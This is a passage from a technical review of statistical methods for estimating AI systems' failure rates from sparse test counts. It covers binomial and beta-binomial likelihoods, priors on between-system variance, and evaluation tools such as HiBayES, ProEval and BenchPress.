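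Schram and colleagues conclude that the hierarchies are "exchangeable", meaning that either factor can serve as the upper level. This differs from the exchangeability of systems, which concerns relabelling the members of one level. The evidence supports their claim for the model with latent positions, whose errors stayed low when the factors swapped levels. The plain nested model's error rose in all three cases and doubled in one, so an analyst who uses a simple shared mean should compare both arrangements.

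Because the grouping treated embedding size as a label, the model also could not interpolate to a size outside the grid. Schram and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest more flexible representations as future work.

They repeated the comparison on machine translation, predicting five hidden curves from the other 25 across 30 ordered language pairs. They measured root-mean-square error on ChrF, which scores character overlap with a reference translation. With a fine-tuned translation model, the error was 7.0 for latent positions, 9.5 for the nested model and 10.4 for a simple average of curves that shared a source or target language. With a model trained from scratch, latent positions and the nested model had nearly equal errors, 4.2 and 4.4.

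A further experiment extended the curves of a translation model with 1.2 billion parameters, using its own early points and the complete curves of two smaller models. In all 12 comparisons, the model with latent positions predicted the last nine points with lower error than the nested model but had a worse average log predictive density, which measures how much probability a forecast gave to the actual outcomes. For translation into Tagalog, its error was less than half the nested model's, but its negative log density was 67.9, against 3.8. Lower error with a worse density means that the predicted intervals were far too narrow. An evaluator who wants the probability that a failure rate exceeds a threshold needs good intervals as much as good point estimates, and the nested model gave better intervals here.

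These experiments all predicted losses and translation scores, which change fairly smoothly with training and give a usable number at every point. None predicted failures. Counts of rare failures give much less information per trial, and many are zero. A zero count makes the observed logit minus infinity, so the normal noise model cannot be used.

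## Fitting the model to counts of failures

Magma and the conditioning formulas for Gaussian processes treat each result as a true value plus normal noise. This is a good approximation for average scores. If a system answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and a normal distribution of that width around 70 stays far from 0 and 100.

Normal approximations work poorly when failures are rare. Two failures in 200 trials give a rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, which includes impossible negative rates. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, as if the evaluators knew the rate exactly. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) warns of both faults when evaluators use normal approximations on small samples. A Gaussian process fitted to such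 rates can also predict negative ones.

The standard model also assigns every result the same noise variance, so it gives a result from 10 trials the same weight as one from 1,000. At a true failure rate of 1%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points after 10 trials and 0.3 after 1,000. The 10-trial result should therefore get a hundredth of the weight. ProEval, an evaluation method built on Gaussian processes, nevertheless uses Gaussian errors for binary scores.

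### A binomial likelihood on the logit scale

The remedy is to model the counts directly. If system j fails k times in n trials at input x,

k ~ Binomial(n, p), with ln(p/(1 − p)) = f_j(x).

The prior on f_j stays the same, with a shared mean process plus a deviation. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of one cell is

kf − n ln(1 + e^f).

The likelihood now accounts for the number of trials automatically, and it can handle a count of zero failures. Twenty passes in a row are strong evidence against a failure rate of 50%, but they barely distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, because the log-likelihood is almost flat at such low rates.

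The curvature of this function, np(1 − p), measures how much information a cell provides about its logit. When failures are rare, it is roughly the expected number of failures. At a failure rate of 1%, 200 trials are about as informative about the logit as 8 trials at a rate of 50%. The corresponding noise variance is approximately 1/k + 1/(n − k). In the invented data set, this variance is 0.51 for systems A to G, which each have 2 failures in 200 trials, and 0.53 for system H with 2 failures in 40. For H with 10 failures in 200, it is 0.11.

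### Laplace, variational and MCMC inference

With normal noise, the posterior has an exact formula. With a binomial likelihood it doesn't, and the analyst has to approximate it.

The **Laplace approximation** replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. For a Gaussian process, this means applying the conditioning formulas repeatedly. At the current estimate f, the algorithm replaces each count with a normally distributed observation of f + (k − np)/(np(1 − p)) with noise variance 1/(np(1 − p)), then updates f, and repeats until f settles. If the current estimated failure rate is 1%, a cell with no failures in 20 trials is treated as an observation of a logit of −5.6 with a noise variance of 5.

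The Laplace approximation fits a symmetric normal distribution to a posterior that is skewed when failures are rare. Suppose a system fails once in 100 trials and its logit has a normal prior centred on a 1% failure rate, with a standard deviation of 1. The approximation gives a 5.7% probability that the true rate exceeds 3%, while numerical integration of the exact posterior gives about 3%. The error is on the cautious side here, but it shows that the approximation can nearly double the probability an evaluator reports.

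**Variational inference** searches a family of convenient distributions, usually normal ones, for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the approximation to the posterior, heavily penalizes placing probability where the posterior has almost none. The approximation therefore tends to be too narrow, particularly when the family ignores correlations between parameters. The method's advantage is its speed on large tables.

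**Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC)** simulates a sequence of parameter values whose distribution converges to the exact posterior. The result is approximate because the simulation stops after a finite number of draws. For *HiBayES*, Luettgau and colleagues run four chains, each with 2,000 warm-up draws and 2,000 to 4,000 draws that they keep. They check that the chains agree, that the simulation had few or no numerical breakdowns, and that the effective number of independent draws is large enough. With eight systems and no Gaussian process, this takes little compute. With a Gaussian process over thousands of cells, each step has to factorize a large covariance matrix, so analysts often use the faster methods instead. They can still run MCMC on a small part of the table to see how far off the faster method is.

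### Extra variation within a cell

The binomial model assumes that all trials in a cell fail independently with the same probability. A cell that mixes an impossible task with nine trivial ones breaks this assumption if the evaluators run each task several times. The beta-binomial model gives each task or group of trials its own failure probability:

θ ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ), k ~ Binomial(n, θ).

The mean of θ is p, and φ sets how tightly the probabilities cluster around it. The variance of the count is

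np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], with ρ = 1/(φ + 1).

The binomial model understates the variance by the factor in brackets, where ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same group. As φ grows, ρ approaches zero and the model reduces to the binomial.

A single count for each system can't determine φ. If the systems' counts vary more than the binomial model predicts, the cause may be real differences between systems (a large τ) or clumped failures within each one (a small φ). The estimates should be shrunk much more if the cause is clumping. To tell the two causes apart, evaluators need several groups of trials for each system, so they should keep the results for each prompt instead of only the totals.

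### Repeated samples and similar prompts

Suppose that, in the version where system H fails 10 of 200 trials, the trials were 20 prompts sampled ten times each, and one prompt produced all ten failures. For estimating the failure rate over new prompts, this is closer to one failure in 20 than to ten in 200. The noise variance on the logit scale is then about 1.05 instead of 0.11, and the evidence against H is much weaker. More generally, m samples of one prompt carry as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent trials, where ρ is the correlation between samples of the same prompt. With ρ = 0.5, ten samples are equivalent to 1.8 independent trials, and no number of samples is equivalent to more than 2.

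Hariri and colleagues give each question its own success probability with a uniform prior, which leads to simple formulas for the average and its uncertainty. Their interval covers the randomness of the answers but not the choice of questions, so its width shrinks towards zero as each question is repeated, even on a test with ten questions. The uniform prior also pulls estimates towards 50%, which overstates rare failures. If a system passes all ten samples on each of 100 questions, it has no failures in 1,000 trials, but the formulas estimate a failure rate of 8.3% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Hariri and colleagues designed the method for ranking systems on mathematics problems, where this pull doesn't change the order. They also allow earlier results to serve as prior counts, which would weaken the pull.

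Different prompts can be near-duplicates too. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the prompts in 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks cluster in an embedding space. On the Hopkins statistic, where 0.5 means randomly scattered points and 1 means tight clusters, all 15 scored between 0.61 and 0.90.

Their model groups prompts into clusters by the similarity of their embeddings and assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same success probability. It treats the number of clusters as unknown. For each possible number, a standard clustering algorithm assigns the prompts to clusters, and the model weights that number by how well those clusters explain the results. The overall score is the unweighted average of the clusters' success probabilities.

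Llewellyn and colleagues tested the clustered model on four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a security-testing tool, with 25 samples per prompt from two small language models. In cross-validation, it cut the mean absolute error by 4% to 73% relative to models without clusters. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On prompts that exploit terminal control codes, the two language models scored 31% and 21% as plain averages, and 26% and 24% after the correction. With clusters based on human labels, they scored 20% and 23%, which reversed their order.

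Part of this change arises because equal weights give the score for a randomly chosen cluster, while a plain average gives the score for a randomly chosen prompt. An evaluator has to decide which distribution of tests the failure rate refers to, and clustering the prompts doesn't determine that. The corrected interval for the first of those models ran from 24% to 28%, narrower than the conventional 22% to 40%, although the correction had reduced the number of independent samples. The narrow interval describes the average over the clusters in this benchmark and leaves out uncertainty about clusters outside the benchmark. The cross-validation didn't test that uncertainty either, because each fold contained prompts from the same human-labelled clusters.

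The uniform prior also biases these results. On the set with the lowest success rate, about 4%, the version that treats every prompt separately gave an estimate of 7%. With 25 samples per prompt, a uniform prior turns one success into an estimate of (1 + 1)/(25 + 2), or 7.4%. A hierarchical prior, which is fitted to the data to reflect where the prompts' probabilities lie, would avoid most of this bias.

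### HiBayES as the first model to fit

*HiBayES* is such a hierarchical model. Its structure for several systems follows the way evaluators organize tests. An overall level on the logit scale comes first, each system departs from it, each domain (such as coding) departs from its system's level, and each benchmark departs from its domain's level. In symbols, each step has the form

lower level = higher level + σz, with z ~ N(0, 1),

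and the bottom level gives the logit in a binomial likelihood. Each layer has its own σ, which plays the role of τ. Writing the departure as σz instead of drawing the lower level directly doesn't change the model, but it makes the MCMC simulation run more smoothly.

With one input and one layer, this is the shared-mean model in which m and every d_j are constants. An evaluator should normally fit it before a Gaussian process, because it needs no kernels over inputs and its few parameters are easier to check. If the remaining errors vary with task length or difficulty, the evaluator can replace the constants with functions and check whether held-out predictions improve. If they don't, the Gaussian process only adds parameters that the data can't determine.

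In the first of Luettgau and colleagues' three examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. *HiBayES* estimated success rates of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, with 95% intervals only a few points wide. A plain average over all questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. *HiBayES* places the overall level midway between the two domains' rates, with an interval wide enough to include both.

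The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. The hierarchical model and ordinary t-tests showed similar differences on the same two benchmarks. Partial pooling changes little when each cell has hundreds or thousands of questions, so this agreement is not evidence of how the two methods compare on sparse tables.

The third example is the closest to agent evaluations with few trials. Four language models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools, with about ten repeats per task and 11,650 observations in all. On most tasks, a language model either always passed or always failed. The beta-binomial model predicted these data better than the binomial model according to WAIC, an estimate of accuracy on new data. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the beta-binomial for agent evaluations generally. They also found that more reasoning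 effort helped o3-mini at all three difficulty levels but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

None of the examples involves rare failures, and two of the prior settings would need to change to handle them. The overall level has a standard normal prior on the logit scale, which puts about 95% of the probability between 12% and 88%. A failure rate of 1% lies 4.6 standard deviations from the prior's centre. The prior should be centred on a plausible failure rate and wide enough to cover the alternatives. The prior on σ would also need to change, because in the first two examples it allows systems and domains to differ by only about 0.1 on the logit scale. Two failures are too little evidence to override that prior, although thousands of answers can.

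The rule Luettgau and colleagues use to compare systems also needs changing. They call two systems equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, but an interval may be wide only because the evaluators ran few trials. With a uniform prior, a system with no failures in 20 trials has an interval from 0 to 13%, which contains the interval of a system with 2 failures in 200. Under this rule the two systems count as equivalent, even though the first could fail 10% of the time and still have about a 12% chance of passing all 20 trials. An evaluator should instead compute the posterior distribution of the difference in failure rates, and from it the probability that the difference exceeds a harmful amount.

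### An early Gaussian process model for accuracy counts

Gaussian processes for sparse accuracy counts predate these methods. *Active Assessment of Prediction Services as Accuracy Surface Over Attribute Combinations* (Piratla, Chakrabarty and Sarawagi, 2021) introduced the Attributed Accuracy Assay, which estimates one image classifier's accuracy for every combination of attributes, such as "young, wearing glasses, smiling". One data set had 4,096 combinations, many with few or no labelled images. In the terms used for pooling across systems, the classifier is the only system and the attribute combinations are the inputs.

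The basic model draws the accuracy at each combination from a Beta distribution. One Gaussian process, passed through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1, gives the mean of that distribution. A second Gaussian process gives its scale, φ, so accuracy can vary more at some combinations than at others. The counts then have a beta-binomial likelihood, and Piratla and colleagues fit the model by variational inference.

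The scale process failed. Its estimates converged to similar values even for combinations whose numbers of observations differed by orders of magnitude. Piratla and colleagues explain that the likelihood keeps rising as the scale grows, so only the Gaussian process prior prevents the scale from going to infinity. This is the same problem as with φ. With one count per combination, the fit is best when the Beta distribution collapses onto the observed rate, so the data contain almost no information about the distribution's spread.

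To fix this, Piratla and colleagues added a second likelihood, which treats the share of observations in each combination as a draw from a Dirichlet distribution with the scales as its parameters. This pushes the scale up where there are many observations and down where there are few. It's a heuristic, since the scale then reflects the amount of data instead of how much accuracy varies. They also smoothed the counts directly, by averaging each combination that had fewer than five observations with its three nearest neighbours.

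The paper reports an average cut of 80% in squared error compared with existing methods, but much smaller gains in its comparison with 2,000 labelled images. Each cell of the table gives two mean squared errors on the paper's scale, first over all combinations and then over the 50 with the lowest true accuracy.

| Classifier | One accuracy for all | Separate Beta distributions | One Gaussian process | Two Gaussian processes | Two, with both fixes |
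|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, small training set | 5.4 / 15.0 | 7.0 / 15.6 | 7.0 / 13.2 | 7.1 / 14.3 | 4.7 / 10.4 |
| Animals, large training set | 3.2 / 9.4 | 4.3 / 10.0 | 3.5 / 8.6 | 3.3 / 7.9 | 2.8 / 5.7 |
| Faces, IMDB | 1.2 / 8.2 | 1.6 / 8.4 | 1.7 / 7.6 | 2.2 / 6.6 | 1.4 / 3.9 |
| Faces, CelebA | 5.2 / 35.9 | 4.7 / 30.3 | 4.9 / 28.1 | 4.6 / 25.9 | 4.3 / 23.3 |

The full method cut the average error by 12% to 33% relative to a single Gaussian process. These reductions are well below the 80% figure, which may reflect experiments in which the method also chose which images to label.

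The errors on the worst combinations are more relevant to safety. On the IMDB classifier, using a single accuracy for all combinations gave the lowest average error, but its error on the worst 50 combinations was more than twice that of the full method. Choosing a method by average error would have hidden the combinations where the classifier did badly. Pooling by similarity exposed them, presumably because combinations with low accuracy were often similar to others with low accuracy.

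### Why few systems barely determine τ

If every system has the same noise variance s² on the logit scale, the observed logits have variance τ² + s², where τ² is the between-system variance. The natural estimate of τ² is therefore the sample variance of the observed logits minus s², or zero if the difference is negative. Averaging the likelihood over the unknown group mean and then maximizing it gives the same estimate.

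An estimate of zero for τ means complete pooling, and an analyst who runs the software without looking at τ may not notice. With eight systems, a true τ of 0.5 and two failures per system (s² ≈ 0.5), the estimate is zero about 30% of the time under the normal approximation. Plain maximum likelihood, which doesn't average over the group mean, gives zero 38% of the time. With 84 systems, the 30% figure falls below 1%.

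A zero estimate of τ is weak evidence that the systems are alike. Gelman (2006) points out in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* that the likelihood stays positive as τ approaches zero, so the data can never rule out a variance of zero. The likelihood is also often nearly as high at values of τ that imply large differences.

Rare failures also make it hard to rule out large values of τ. A system with no failures fits about equally well at a logit of −8 or −20, so if most counts are zero, a very wide population can explain them. Simulations of logistic models have produced some variance estimates that were too low and others that were too high. In *Fitting logistic multilevel models with crossed random effects* (2016), maximum likelihood with a Laplace approximation sometimes gave a variance of exactly zero. A Bayesian method based on nested Laplace approximations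 avoided zeros but sometimes gave variances above 2, which the study classed as unrealistic.

### Choosing a prior for τ

A half-normal prior is the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero. It allows τ to be near zero and makes values several times the prior's scale very unlikely. A half-t prior also peaks at zero but has a heavier tail, so strong data can move τ to larger values. The half-Cauchy is the half-t with one degree of freedom. Gelman recommended a uniform prior on τ for five or more groups and the half-t family for fewer. In his example of coaching programmes at eight schools, the uniform prior worked well. With only three of the schools, it gave implausibly large values of τ, and a half-Cauchy prior removed most of them.

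Gelman advised against the inverse-gamma prior on τ², once a common default. With very small parameters, this prior has a sharp peak near zero, though it looks uninformative, and it caused much stronger shrinkage in the eight-schools data. In a later blog post, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), he favoured a half-normal with scale 1.

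Boundary-avoiding priors have zero density at τ = 0, so the peak of the posterior can never be at zero. They are meant for methods that use a single best value of τ, as Magma does for its hyperparameters. Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013), in *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models*, suggest a default that amounts to multiplying the likelihood by τ. When the maximum-likelihood estimate is zero, the estimate with this prior is about one standard error above zero. *Maximum softly-penalized likelihood for mixed effects logistic regression* (2022) shows that a similar default in a popular R package for logistic models rules out estimates of zero but not infinite ones. An analyst who averages over τ has less need of such a prior, because a posterior that includes zero also includes larger values.

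The table below shows the results of applying these choices to systems A to H. The calculations treat each observed logit as normal, with the noise variances given earlier, and average over an unknown group mean. τ is the single best value in the first two rows and the posterior median in the others. H's observed failure rate is 5% in both versions.

| Choice for τ | τ, H fails 2 of 40 | Estimate for H | τ, H fails 10 of 200 | Estimate for H |
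|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0 | 1.2% | 0.60 | 3.8% |
| Boundary-avoiding | 0.43 | 1.8% | 0.71 | 4.0% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.2% | 0.10 | 2.1% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.22 | 1.5% | 0.53 | 3.4% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.28 | 1.6% | 0.63 | 3.7% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.5 | 0.21 | 1.5% | 0.55 | 3.5% |
| Uniform | 0.31 | 1.7% | 0.70 | 3.8% |

The scale of the prior matters far more here than its shape. At a scale of 0.5, the half-normal and half-Cauchy give almost the same answers. But the half-normal with scale 0.1, which *HiBayES* uses in several layers, pulls the estimate for H down to 2.1% even when H has 10 failures in 200 trials (5%). Maximum likelihood does well with those 200 trials but pools completely in the version where H has only 40.

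An evaluator can choose the scale by translating τ into failure rates. If the typical rate is 1%, a τ of 0.1 puts 95% of systems between 0.8% and 1.2%. A τ of 1 puts them between 0.14% and 6.7%, and a τ of 2 between 0.02% and 34%. A prior that nearly excludes a τ of 1 therefore assumes that no system is several times worse than the rest, when the evaluation is often meant to find out whether one is.

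Medical statisticians face the same problem when they combine a few small trials. *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (2016) considers half-normal priors with scales of 0.5 and 1 for τ, the spread of log odds ratios. With a scale of 0.5, τ has a prior median of 0.34 and a 95% interval from 0.02 to 1.12. *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016) advises a scale of 1 if very large differences are possible. These scales describe treatment effects in comparable trials, and AI systems with different safety training could differ more. A scale of 1 is therefore a more reasonable starting point than 0.5, and an evaluator should report how the estimates change at 0.5 and 2.

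One unusual group can change the estimates for all the others. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) analyses four studies, three with effects between 0.5 and 0.8 and one near 2. Even with a half-normal prior of scale 0.5, the outlier raised the estimate of the heterogeneity τ so much that all four studies' estimates shrank very little toward the mean. In an AI evaluation, the outlier would stay visible, but the ordinary systems would lose most of the precision they would have gained from pooling.

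Earlier evaluations can be a better basis for choosing the scale than convention. *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2022) adds a layer to the model that treats the values of τ from many past meta-analyses as draws from one distribution, such as a half-normal with unknown scale. The fitted distribution then becomes the prior for τ in the next analysis. An institute that has tested several generations of systems could do the same with its past failure counts, if the new systems differ from one another about as much as the old ones did.

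## How much pooling improves ordinary benchmark scores

Three methods from 2026 use other systems' results to predict a new system's benchmark scores. ProEval uses other systems' answers to the same questions, BenchPress uses their scores on whole benchmarks, and the Product Kernel Perspective Space uses their responses to different questions. All three are usually more accurate than an estimate from a handful of the new system's own results. Their typical errors are about one to ten percentage points, which is small enough to be useful for ordinary scores but very large for rare failures.

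### A prior learned from other systems' answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, describe a Google DeepMind method that estimates a system's average failure rate on a benchmark from about 1% of the questions. Each question is an input, and the score is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it passes. Suppose N reference systems have already answered all M questions, and y_ij is the score of system i on question j. ProEval computes the mean score on each question and the covariance between each pair of questions:

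û_j = (1/N) Σ_i y_ij

Σ̂_jl = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_i (y_ij − û_j)(y_il − û_l).

These become the prior mean and kernel for the new system. This assumes that every system's score function, including the new one's, comes from the same Gaussian process. It is the shared-mean model again, with û estimating the shared mean and Σ̂ estimating the deviation kernel k1. ProEval treats both estimates as exact.

The method then applies Bayesian quadrature, which uses a Gaussian process to estimate the average of an unknown function. The estimated failure rate is the average of the posterior means over all M questions, and its variance is the sum of all the posterior covariances divided by M². At each step, ProEval tests the question that would reduce this variance most. The variance doesn't depend on the answers, so evaluators can choose all the questions in advance.

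In a small example, three reference systems have answered four questions, the noise variance is 1/6, and the new system fails question 2.

| Question | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | Prior mean | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fail | fail | pass | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 2 | fail | pass | pass | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 3 | pass | pass | fail | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | pass | pass | pass | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 0.33 | 0.44 |

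ProEval would choose question 2 first because only system 1 failed it, and system 1 had the most failures overall. The new system's answer to that question removes two-thirds of the variance of the estimated average. If the new system had passed, the estimate would have dropped to 0.28.

Question 4 has a prior mean and variance of zero because all three reference systems passed it. If the new system failed it, the formulas would treat the failure entirely as noise, and the estimates for all four questions would not change. Testing such a question also can't reduce the variance, so there is no reason for ProEval to test it.

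*BayesAME* (2026) builds a similar Gaussian prior but groups questions with similar reference scores into buckets. The prior then describes the new system's ability on each bucket, while the system's results on individual questions within a bucket can still vary. This reduces overreliance on the prior when there are few reference systems or when scores are binary, since many questions then have identical reference scores. As evaluators test more questions, the estimate relies more on the observed scores, and it equals the true score once they have tested the whole benchmark.

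### What a few reference systems can determine

On every question, the reference systems' deviations from the mean û sum to zero, so any one system's deviations can be calculated from the others'. With N reference systems, the covariance matrix therefore has rank at most N − 1. ProEval's estimate for a new system is û plus a weighted sum of these deviations, so it can only combine differences that already exist among the reference systems. With the 15 reference systems used in the experiments, the prior allows at most 14 independent directions of variation across the 1,603 StrategyQA questions.

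When there are few systems, correlations also arise by chance. In the example, questions 1 and 3 have a correlation of −1 because system 3 was the only one to pass question 1 and the only one to fail question 3. Three systems are too few to tell whether that pattern is real.

Huang and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased and give a bound on its error. The theorem compares the estimate with the one that the true prior would have given, not with the system's actual failure rate, so it assumes that the new system belongs to the same population as the others. It also requires N to be much larger than the number of tests t. With probability 1 − δ, the difference is at most

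√[4M(t + 1 + 2√(tL) + 2L − 2/N) / ((N − t − 2)δ)] × √(κ + σ²), with L = ln(4M/δ),

where κ is an upper limit on the prior variance at any question.

The bound is uninformative for the experiments. For StrategyQA, a 1% budget is 16 tests, so with 15 reference systems N − t − 2 is negative and the formula does not apply. For SVAMP, a set of 700 simple arithmetic problems, the budget is 7 tests. With 95% confidence, κ = 0.25 and no noise, the bound is then about 330, for a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 66 million reference systems. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is informative only if N grows faster than M, and suggest that developers could reach large values of N by counting the many checkpoints and variants of a model in training. However, those would be much more alike than independent draws from a population of systems. The method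 therefore has to be judged by its measured errors.

### ProEval's errors at a 1% budget

Huang and colleagues tested 16 systems on nine datasets covering mathematics, reasoning, law, images and safety ratings. On the safety datasets, a failure means the system's judgement of a piece of content disagreed with the human label. The table gives absolute errors in percentage points for selected cases. The last two columns both use the prior learned from other systems' scores, the first with randomly selected questions and the second with questions selected by ProEval.

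| System | Dataset | Random sampling | Learned prior, random questions | Learned prior, selected questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ToxicChat (toxicity) | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MMLU (law) | 6.3 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | StrategyQA (reasoning) | 6.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DICES (conversation safety) | 10.0 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
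| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 6.3 | 32.3 | 29.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 7.6 | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | DICES | 6.0 | 17.2 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Jigsaw (toxicity) | 5.1 | 12.5 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | GSM8K | 2.7 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average error over all nine datasets falls from 6.7 points with random sampling to 2.7 with the learned prior, and to 1.5 when ProEval also selects the questions. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the other systems' results. The comparison omits the simplest form of pooling, which would report the other systems' average failure rate without testing the new system, so it doesn't show how much the few tests contribute.

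There are 140 such comparisons across all 16 systems, with some missing because two of the systems can't process images. The learned prior with selected questions had a lower error than random sampling in 116, a higher error in 23, and the same error in one, so its overall advantage is clear. Individual comparisons are weak evidence, because each error for the learned prior comes from a single deterministic run, while each error for random sampling is an average over five runs.

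The losses include some very large errors. On GSM8K, the pooled estimate of Gemma 3 12B's failure rate was off by 30 points, while 13 random questions gave an average error of 6 points. Most of the reference systems rarely fail these problems, so the pooled estimate was almost certainly too low, making a system that fails unusually often look much more reliable than it was.

ProEval's headline result is that it needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples than its competitors to come within one percentage point of the true rate. This result comes from evaluating Gemini 2.5 Flash on four datasets, where the learned prior often needed only one or two tests. The measure counts tests until the error first reaches one point, even if the error later rises again. With the full 1% budget of 13 to 20 tests, errors on the same datasets were between 0.6 and 1.6 points. In practice, the true rate is also unknown,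 so an evaluator can't tell when an estimate has come within a point of it.

Pooling worked less well when ProEval relied on the similarity of prompts. When a benchmark has no scores from other systems, the kernel compares embeddings of its questions instead. In that setting, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and standard embeddings, ProEval had a higher error than random sampling on three of nine datasets. In the main setting, where the prior mean came from other systems' scores but the kernel still used embeddings, its error was higher on seven of the nine. Tuning the embeddings on earlier results reduced that to five. Prompts with similar content evidently don't always have similar failure rates.

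ProEval can also search for failures instead of estimating their frequency. It picks questions that the Gaussian process predicts are likely failures but whose outcomes are still uncertain. On StrategyQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed up to 48% of the questions ProEval picked, compared with 17% of random ones. On GSM8K, the corresponding figures were up to 30% and 7%. Another version gives a language model likely failures as examples and prompts it to write harder questions. Because the search deliberately targets difficult questions, the percentages for its picks can't serve as failure rates for ordinary use.

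### Gaussian errors for binary scores

ProEval assumes normally distributed noise, which keeps the formulas for the average failure rate exact. Huang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process classifier, which models binary outcomes properly but needs a Laplace approximation. At a 1% budget, the classifier's errors were 16.5 points on StrategyQA and 5.2 on SVAMP, compared with 2.2 and 1.7 for the normal-noise version with tuned embeddings.

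Huang and colleagues say the classifier needs more work before anyone draws firm conclusions. The result is weak evidence against binomial likelihoods in general. The Gaussian version can estimate an average well even if it is wrong about individual questions, because errors in opposite directions cancel. This cancellation helps most when failures are common, because when nearly every true value is zero, the estimates can err substantially in only one direction.

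### Choosing which systems to borrow from

Huang and colleagues also measured how the choice of reference systems affects the error. Priors that used Gemma 3 12B as the source gave errors above 10 points for the four target systems in the test, and those that used GPT-3.5 Turbo or Gemini 3 Pro gave errors above 7. For a closely matched pair, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was below 1 point. In a related experiment on GSM8K, which built each prior from two reference systems, poor pairs gave up to 100 times the error of good ones. These tests show that negative transfer can be severe, but they probably exaggerate the harm that one unsuitable system would do among a dozen good ones, because a covariance from two systems has rank 1.

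To prevent it, ProEval clusters the systems by their question-level scores on other benchmarks and builds the prior only from the new system's cluster. If that cluster has fewer than three systems, it gives no estimate. If the new system has no earlier results to cluster by, ProEval uses every available reference system. Using them all raised the average error for Gemini 2.5 Flash only from 1.5 to 1.9 points, but that system resembles most of the others.

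The clusters only partly predict where pooling fails. When Huang and colleagues clustered the systems by their SVAMP answers, Gemma 3 12B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3 32B fell outside the main group. Gemma 3 12B and GPT-3.5 Turbo account for 7 of the 23 cases where pooling lost to random sampling, but Qwen3 32B had none. The other 16 came from the main group, including four from Claude Opus 4.5 and three from Gemini 3 Flash. Systems that answer similarly on one benchmark evidently don't always fail similarly on another.

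### Predicting whole benchmarks with BenchPress

Evaluators often have only a system's overall score on each benchmark. BenchPress, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos developed at Microsoft Research, predicts the missing scores in their reduced table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. It converts percentage scores to logits, standardizes each benchmark, and predicts the value for system i on benchmark b as

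overall mean + system offset + benchmark offset + u_i1 v_b1 + u_i2 v_b2.

The offsets are simple averages of the observed scores. The last two terms are the factors, which describe how well system i's strengths match what benchmark b requires. BenchPress fits them by least squares with a penalty on large values of u and v. This is equivalent to giving u and v normal priors centred on zero, so it shrinks predictions towards the sum of the mean and the offsets. The factors correspond to two latent processes in a linear coregionalization model, except that BenchPress has no kernel over inputs and learns a benchmark's position only from its scores.

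Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because adding more increased the error on hidden scores. Two factors also explained between 91% and 98% of the variance in blocks of the table with no missing cells, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the blocks were small. One had 42 systems but only four benchmarks, and another had 13 benchmarks but only six systems. In the completed table, the first factor follows general capability, and the second separates long-context and coding benchmarks from web-search and competition-mathematics ones.

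When half of each system's scores were hidden, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. Predicting each benchmark's average gave a median error of about 10 points, and adjusting that average for the system's overall strength gave about 8. BenchPress's error is not far above the noise in the data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that random variation in a system's answers can change its score by 1 to 3 points between runs, and that different evaluation software can shift it by more than 5. GPT-5.5, given scores from five similar systems, had an error of 4.7 points when the prompt hid the names of systems and benchmarks, and 3.5 when it included them. The improvement may come partly from memorized published scores.

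BenchPress gives every observed score the same weight, even though its benchmarks range from 6 problems to many thousands. A score of 50% on a 30-question mathematics contest has a standard error of about 9 points.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 newly released systems, using only systems already available at the time and a few of each new system's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the median counts each revealed score as an error of zero. For a system with 40 known scores, revealing ten makes a quarter of the errors zero, so the overall median is the 33rd percentile of the errors on the hidden scores. Their result that five well-chosen benchmarks recover the rest of the table to within 3.9 points also counts revealed scores as zero error, and they chose those five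 benchmarks using the same table.

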